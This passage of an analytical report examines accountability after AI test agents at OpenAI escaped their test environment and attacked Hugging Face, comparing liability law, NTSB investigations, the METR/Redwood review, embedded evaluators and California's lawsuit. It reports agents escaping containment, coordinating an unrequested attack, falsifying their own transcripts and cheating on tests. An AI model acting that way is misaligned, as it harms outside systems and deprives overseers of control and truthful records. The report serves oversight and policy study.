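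Strict liability solves the compensation problem but may still leave it unclear who inside the company was responsible. A court that does not have to consider whether OpenAI took reasonable care has little reason to establish who approved the restart on 7 July. For this reason, Nissenbaum, who also favoured strict liability for some software, warned against confusing the duty to compensate with accountability. Two other legal devices target individuals.

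In Britain, the Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after the financial crisis and an interest-rate-rigging scandal. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *Changing Banking for Good*, had found that top bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the regime, a bank needs the regulator's approval to appoint a senior manager. It must also give the regulator a written statement of that manager's responsibilities and keep a map of how responsibilities are divided across the bank.

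If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area. The regulator must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An earlier version of this regime would have made managers prove their innocence, but the government abandoned it.

A regulator has already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied on a contractor. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by SABIS, a company in the same group, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised its supplier properly. A comparable rule for AI would have required a named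 manager at each of Irregular's clients to show how they had checked the test environment.

Suppose a similar regime had covered OpenAI in July 2026, and a rule had required hacking tests to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI would have told a regulator months earlier which manager was responsible for those tests. The regulator would have had to examine what that manager did before the restart, and could not have punished the manager simply because the agents escaped.

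The manager would have a real defence. Staff had spent 5 and 6 July on repairs, including removing the shared password from new work. OpenAI says that on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but it does not say whether staff or agents made them. If staff did, they had at least tested part of the repair.

The case against the manager would concern failures to act. The rebuilt server was running within six hours of responders opening a security incident, and agents reached the internet again within about 24 hours of the tests resuming. Nobody had switched on the reasoning monitor. The manager apparently didn't know about the message board, but regulators can also consider what a manager ought to have known. A reasonable manager would probably have asked what the agents had been doing on the server for nine days, and people at OpenAI already knew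 part of the answer. The public evidence would give a regulator good reason to open a case, but it isn't yet strong enough to win one.

American law has a harsher rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, whose company had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. Prosecutors had to show only that he stood in a "responsible relation" to a danger the public could not guard against, not that he knew about the shipments.

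The Court explained the rule further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors told him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and found more in Baltimore in late 1971. They wrote to him in January 1972 and found rodents again that March. Park said he had delegated the matter to dependable subordinates, but the Philadelphia warning counted against him because it suggested that he could not rely on them. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and he had not done so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

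Park's fine was only $250, but later penalties have been heavier. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg producer, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine could not apply to the restart today. It requires an underlying offence that does not depend on intent, and the main US computer-fraud statute covers people who act knowingly or intentionally. If Congress made it an offence to let a hacking test reach outside systems, OpenAI's senior executives could be prosecuted. They could hardly claim to have been powerless, because they could have kept the tests switched off, even though they could not have repaired a flaw that nobody had found. The compromise on 5 July would be the equivalent of the first infested warehouse in *Park*. Inspectors had written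 to Park personally, whereas no public evidence shows that OpenAI's top executives heard about the server before the restart. That difference is important, but a jury could still convict them under *Park*.

That result seems too harsh for a single restart, particularly if the staff involved honestly believed the repair was sufficient. The British approach fits better because managers can show that they behaved reasonably. It also gives them a reason to seek out bad news and to want a system that brings them warnings like the one in May, since they may have to answer for what they should have known. This approach is compatible with protecting engineers who report their own errors, because the legal duty rests on the people above them.

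### What managers can say in reply

Managers can reply that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and experiments support this. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described to participants a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Most participants who judged the decision beforehand thought the precaution unnecessary, but most of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for omitting it. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference. A court or regulator judging OpenAI would face the same difficulty.

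The reply is strongest for the first warning in late May, because little is known about what else the team was dealing with. It is weaker for 27 June, when responders knew that agents were moving through the network. It has little force for the restart on 7 July, because responders had discovered an administrator-level compromise two days earlier. A reviewer can therefore criticise the restart using only what OpenAI knew at the time. That doesn't prove the restart was negligent, because OpenAI has not published its reasons.

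OpenAI's managers had ample reason to expect agents to try to get out, although they can also say in their defence that some of the behaviour was new. The agents found flaws that the software's developer did not know about, and hundreds of them coordinated an attack that nobody had requested. But models had been cheating on tests for some time. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that METR had reported a few months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recounts that an OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, the unreleased model that OpenAI suspended before disclosing the Hugging Face break-in had hacked its way onto the internet and published test results it had been told to keep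 private.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident (Toner, 2026), which undermines the claim that it was a surprise. But she added that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. If so, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues go too far in writing that there is "no evidence" that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could have stopped these agents by turning the tests off, as it eventually did, but making capable agents reliably stay within limits while they work is a separate, unsolved problem. Managers who know it is unsolved have more reason to be careful about a restart.

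The third reply is that engineers need to understand a model's behaviour to repair it, and here the evidence clearly favours the developers. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks suggested that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to attack outside systems. An investigation confined to approvals and reporting lines would never have found this. Similarly, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly "prosaic". If he is right, better passwords and clearer lines of authority would have delayed an escape without removing the models' tendency to attempt one.

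Explaining a model's behavior does not excuse its managers, however. Anthropic's finding raises the question of who was responsible for checking the training tasks and what they did when reviewers reported cheating. The impossible tasks in OpenAI's test also raise a question about management, because someone had the authority to remove them.

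## Who investigates, with what access, and who controls the report

An investigator would have to question managers and read their messages to find out who at OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Whether an investigator can do that depends mostly on terms set before the work begins. The six most important are who appoints and pays the investigator, which dates and questions are in scope, whether the investigator can compel evidence, who controls the report's text, what the public can read, and who follows up on the recommendations.

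The NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, is a useful benchmark for all six. It has authority only over transport, so it played no part in the Hugging Face case. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely.

### Six features of a review

A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Even an honest reviewer who hopes for another invitation may pick the milder of two defensible phrases, or drop a question that annoys the company. Congress funds the NTSB, and the president nominates its five members, so the board does not depend on airlines for future work. It is less well protected from politics. President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

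An inquiry's scope probably affects its findings more than anything else, because a reviewer can describe every event in the chosen period accurately and still miss the decision that mattered. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it was free to examine Uber's earlier decision to cut its test crews. An inquiry limited to the last six seconds before the crash would have missed that decision.

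The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and ask a federal court to enforce them. A reviewer without this power sees only what the company provides and may not know what is missing. The board still needs the industry's help, because it cannot employ a specialist in every engine and flight computer. Under its party system, it invites companies whose products or staff were involved to send technical experts. These experts help gather facts and may propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis. Companies may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages.

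*Safety in the Skies* (2000), by the research organisation RAND, points out that the party system has a weakness because a manufacturer that expects lawsuits helps collect the evidence. The board's main protection is that it can remove a company that breaks the rules and continue without it. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information about the crash before the board had checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. The board still completed the investigation and announced its conclusions in February 2020, which a reviewer who depends on voluntary access could not have done.

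A company that controls a report's text can weaken a finding without deleting it, by removing supporting evidence or asking for a change of emphasis. In NTSB investigations, companies may comment, but the board's members vote on the findings and the probable cause. Federal law restricts the release of trade secrets, but the board may publish them to protect health and safety after considering the owner's objections.

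The board also opens a public docket containing its investigators' factual reports and material such as interview transcripts, photographs and data. Readers can use it to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. A docket on the Hugging Face incident might have included interviews with the on-call staff, whose reasons for letting the tests continue on 27 June remain unknown. To reduce the risk that publicity discourages candour, Congress bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but permits transcripts of the relevant parts.

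The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it tracks them and publishes whether it considers each response acceptable. The secretary of transportation must reply formally within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. A reviewer who leaves after delivering a report cannot follow up in these ways, so the public has to take the company's word that it has fixed the problem.

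Federal law also bars the use of the board's report in lawsuits for damages over an accident. In its regulations, the board interprets this as covering its conclusions, such as the probable cause, but not its investigators' factual reports, which victims can still use in court. If the conclusions could decide a lawsuit, the companies in the party system would have much more reason to contest their wording.

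The main argument against copying the board's approach for AI is that it is slow. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, although the board issued a preliminary report in the meantime. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced the model under investigation several times. A quick review with weaker powers could be more useful to engineers about to start the next training run, as long as nobody treats its findings as final.

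### Inquiries run through lawyers

Companies often ask a law firm to investigate a serious failure. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. A related rule protects documents that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare because they expect litigation. A company can therefore learn who approved a test and lawfully refuse to give a court its interview notes.

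The privilege covers communications but not facts. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers interviewed the on-call staff in August about their advice on 27 June. A regulator could not normally obtain the interview notes, but it could ask the staff the same questions under oath and demand the messages they sent in June. Privilege mostly harms people who have no power to do either, such as customers, journalists and other developers.

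A court can order a company to hand over an investigation report even if lawyers directed the investigation. After Capital One, an American bank, disclosed a data breach in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

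Lawyers can avoid that result by restricting what investigators write and who reads it. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers frequently told investigators to leave out recommendations, limited which employees could read the findings, and sometimes discouraged written reports. Privilege can make it harder for a company's engineers to prevent a similar incident.

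Legal privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up. The driverless-taxi company Cruise published its law firm's report on a 2023 crash, but OpenAI published only a summary of the law-firm review of Sam Altman's removal that year. If lawyers are running the review of incident processes that OpenAI promised in August 2026, OpenAI could use privilege to withhold the findings from a court as well as from the public.

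A company that relies on legal privilege can announce a favourable conclusion and withhold the interviews behind it, although courts sometimes decide that disclosing part of an inquiry waives protection for the rest. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does almost the reverse, publishing the facts and keeping its conclusions out of damages suits.

### The METR and Redwood report

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited researchers from two nonprofits to investigate: METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published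 its own report the same day, and the three investigators had not seen it beforehand.

METR took no fee for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It therefore depends on developers much less for income than for access, which donors cannot provide.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but in practice the work covered one week because nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the compromised server and erased the agents' messages. They accepted OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July were missing from what they saw.

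The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the investigators agreed that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

Among other things, the agreement did not cover the agents' activity in May or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's investigation or its plans for repair. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

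The investigation's official dates covered the two decisions that OpenAI has explained least, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, but none of its seven questions did. The investigators recorded that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments", which confirms that somebody approved the restart, whereas OpenAI said only that the tests "resumed". The investigators were not asked to find out who approved it or why. A longer period would have made little difference to accountability without a question about who made the decisions.

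### What the investigators could see

OpenAI eventually gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

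The investigators had trouble establishing whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. Their transcripts included only three of the agents that had written those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

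OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which they already had. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The extra material changed the findings, and the investigators discovered only during the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

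The first transcripts came from a reasonable search that missed most of the relevant activity, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose them to mislead anyone. The investigators noticed the gap because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. Few reviewers have a second source that good. An investigator of the restart would need something similar, such as a full export of the relevant team's messages, to check whether a manager's selection left anything out.

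The three investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review in six days, too many to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had played a small part in the attack. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. They had no time to study the results of some of their searches. But METR thought the work would have been infeasible without AI.

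### Who controlled the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training and the investigators' methods.

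The investigators could tell readers about these cuts. A statement on the first page says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. This disclosure is valuable because readers at least know whether the investigators considered the evidence intact, but it is limited because the two sides negotiated the wording that described each redaction.

OpenAI returned comments or redactions at least four times between 2 and 24 August. The investigators say they made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They also say they worried that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and admit that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

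Critics argued that this was not an independent investigation as other industries use the term, because the team was tiny, the questions were narrow, and OpenAI could edit the result and decline to invite the same people next time. Some objected most to the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, because relying on a model this way would be dangerous if a future model were protecting other copies of itself.

METR's defence was that OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand transcripts, and expanded access when the investigators found gaps. METR called this "an excellent precedent" for investigating similar incidents. The record supports much of this defence. OpenAI could have refused a second visit after the first produced a draft that was, by its own account, inconclusive, and the published version contains far more about the agents than outsiders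 could have found on their own.

The critics are right about independence, but their objections affect some findings more than others. There is little reason to doubt the investigators' broad account of how agents communicated, which rests on a large set of records that they tested for completeness. The anecdotes, which an AI model selected, warrant more caution. The report cannot support any conclusion about how OpenAI's staff and managers behaved, so OpenAI would be wrong to cite it as evidence that outsiders had examined its handling of the incident.

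Another review shows how much such rights depend on negotiation. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the software OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They had deep access to internal code and documents, on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary in October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

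### What METR proposed

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of how incidents should be investigated. It wanted developers to log cases of agents acting against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's earlier survey of several developers had documented 44 such incidents.

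An investigation under this proposal would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone. It would then look for the cause in training. For example, investigators might search the training data for earlier cases in which a model had earned a reward by escaping its test environment. They could also retrain a model without some of that data and check whether the behaviour weakened. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned repairs dealt with the cause.

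METR wanted to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. At OpenAI, it received most of the transcripts and some interviews, but could not run the main model or investigate its training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report is best understood as a narrower investigation.

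Even under METR's full proposal, investigators would mainly examine the model. The proposal's question about active safeguards could lead them to ask why nobody had switched on OpenAI's reasoning monitor, but it has no separate question about who approved a test or ignored a warning. METR's researchers are well suited to tracing a behaviour through training data, but accident investigators and auditors have more practice in reconstructing management decisions from emails and conflicting interviews.

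METR has also been looking into Anthropic's incidents. While preparing evidence for an outsider, Anthropic's staff found the tests they had missed, so such preparation can evidently make a company search more carefully. By 23 November, METR had listed no report on those incidents, but it had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. In those reviews, METR assessed a case that Anthropic had written.

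### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased model much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how staff respond to an alarm, as on the model.

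On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company promised "deep access" and connected the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The work differs considerably between them:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
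- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It may set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still had no agreed scope.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of finished models. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

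Mowshowitz gives most of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. The team can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable.

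The rules on interviews are the most restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team knew its training tasks rewarded cheating. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's list of approved staff, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

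That last right, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", would prevent OpenAI from hiding that it had restricted the evidence, but it would not tell readers what the engineer had said. The rule also probably discourages the people with the most useful information from speaking, since an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may not want the company to join the conversation. METR's July proposal and the NTSB's practice both treat interviews as basic evidence.

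Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters for accountability because messages written at the time are less likely to be distorted by hindsight than interviews months later. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He knew the earlier arrangements well because he had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation, but he also had a dispute with OpenAI.

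OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to additional employees. OpenAI also has some good reasons for caution. The Straits Times reports that developers worry evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. Evaluators have their own security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

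These reasons justify controls on copying model code or training methods, but they are less convincing as grounds for OpenAI to decide which employees may speak. An assessor could read messages on a company device and have their notes checked for trade secrets before leaving, much as the evaluators of the monitoring system worked on devices that stayed in the building.

The four assessments also leave OpenAI's management largely unexamined. Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is a second assessment that Transluce hopes to carry out in early 2027, which would examine how test results influence decisions to release a model. This limited scope is consistent with OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessments as a way to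 confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety, and even an independent and rigorous check of such claims can leave out who made a decision.

The programme had produced no findings by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion. It was too early to tell, because Apollo had announced the four-month project less than three weeks earlier. An inconclusive report would still be informative if Apollo used its right to explain which restrictions had caused the uncertainty.

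The table compares the NTSB with the three reviews of OpenAI whose terms are best known.

| Feature | NTSB | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood on monitoring | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and payment | Congress funds it; the president nominates members | OpenAI invited them; no fee, but free use of models | OpenAI admitted one researcher from each organisation | OpenAI chose Apollo |
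| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions; dates set by OpenAI | The monitoring system up to 21 July | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Requests only | Deep access by agreement | By agreement; OpenAI may withhold some material |
| Control of text | The board, after companies comment | OpenAI could redact; authors could say so | OpenAI could redact; authors could not independently say so | OpenAI can redact, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
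| Publication | Report and public docket | Detailed report with some paraphrased evidence | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports planned |
| Follow-up | Tracks responses but cannot enforce them | Planned repairs out of scope | Authors had not verified the repairs | OpenAI says more assessments will follow |

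## What regulators and courts have imposed

Unlike the researchers who reviewed OpenAI's incidents, regulators and courts can fine the company, halt its tests and question its managers under oath. No court had ruled on the Hugging Face intrusion when California sued OpenAI in November 2026. An older case, against the driverless-taxi company Cruise, has concluded and is a better guide to what a company pays.

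### What Cruise paid

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the taxi towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published in January 2024, found that staff had tried to show officials a full video but that poor internet connections probably disrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The lawyers blamed poor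 leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that anyone had intended to deceive officials.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine senior leaders, including its chief operating officer and chief legal officer, and laid off about 900 other employees.

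The fines came much later.

| Authority | Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |
| **Total** | | **$2,112,500** | |

The last fine was part of Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend it while the company meets certain conditions. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to cooperate and run a compliance programme for three years, after which prosecutors would drop the charge. They charged no individuals. Boeing made the same kind of agreement over its 737 MAX aircraft.

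General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, recorded about $478 million in restructuring costs for the business in the last quarter of 2023, roughly 226 times the fines. The comparison is rough because Cruise chose to stop operating outside California and some of the costs came from later business decisions. The figure leaves out lost fares and Cruise's settlement with the injured woman, which press reports put at $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

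All three fines punished Cruise for what it told officials or failed to tell them. The suspension did the company far more harm, and California could impose it within weeks because Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road. OpenAI needed no comparable permit to run hacking tests.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties, whom the state can identify later. Bonta has not named any of OpenAI's managers as a defendant.

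California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI misled people by describing its tests as tightly controlled and constantly monitored, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. Nuisance law traditionally deals with things like polluted water. The state argues that the possible harm to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

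The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for allegations that a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove. Its claim that the intrusion was foreseeable looks strong, at least for the period after staff discovered the server compromise on 5 July. Its claim that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it is harder to reconcile with the public record. In OpenAI's published chronology, the company made the connection after an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, and then told Hugging Face. OpenAI was late in either version, but the two imply different monitoring failures.

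Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The Vanguard USA quotes Bonta's office using a more alarming description, "at least 80 cyber incidents". International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. Some may have been minor. The figure can't be compared directly with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified, because one incident can affect many organisations and an agent can escape control without reaching any.

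### The obstruction allegation and OpenAI's reply

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but would not give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state wants far more because the models could affect almost anything connected to a computer network.

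OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes the claim about severity, citing the June break-in at an Australian government health portal.

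Only 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, so a slow response would not prove obstruction. OpenAI's failure to describe the more than 80 incidents it was able to count is harder to explain, unless its lawyers objected to particular details. A judge can settle whether there was obstruction by comparing the state's requests with what OpenAI handed over.

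Pusateri's main reply was that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint about unfair treatment has some force because Anthropic, Meta and Google had incidents too. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. But the argument may weaken OpenAI's defence, because if every major developer knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the intrusion.

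OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports published in August, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither report identifies who approved the restart, so OpenAI can't use them to answer the allegation about its oversight.

### What California could win

The state wants an order to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be

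80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the court counted a very large number of misleading communications. If California proves that OpenAI's safety claims misled customers, the state could ask the court to count violations the same way. A penalty for deceiving customers could therefore be much larger than one for losing control of agents.

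Money may be the least important part of the case. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened. Before trial in American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. California could use this process to ask who approved the restart on 7 July, although legal privilege would still protect what employees told OpenAI's lawyers. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle first.

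### Florida's request to stop development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, over ChatGPT's effects on the public, especially children. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Florida has gone further than California by naming an executive, but its case does not concern the decisions that preceded the intrusion.

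On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, from calling ChatGPT safe, and from designing it to prolong conversations. Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted hacks of US government sites and the break-in at the Australian health system, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

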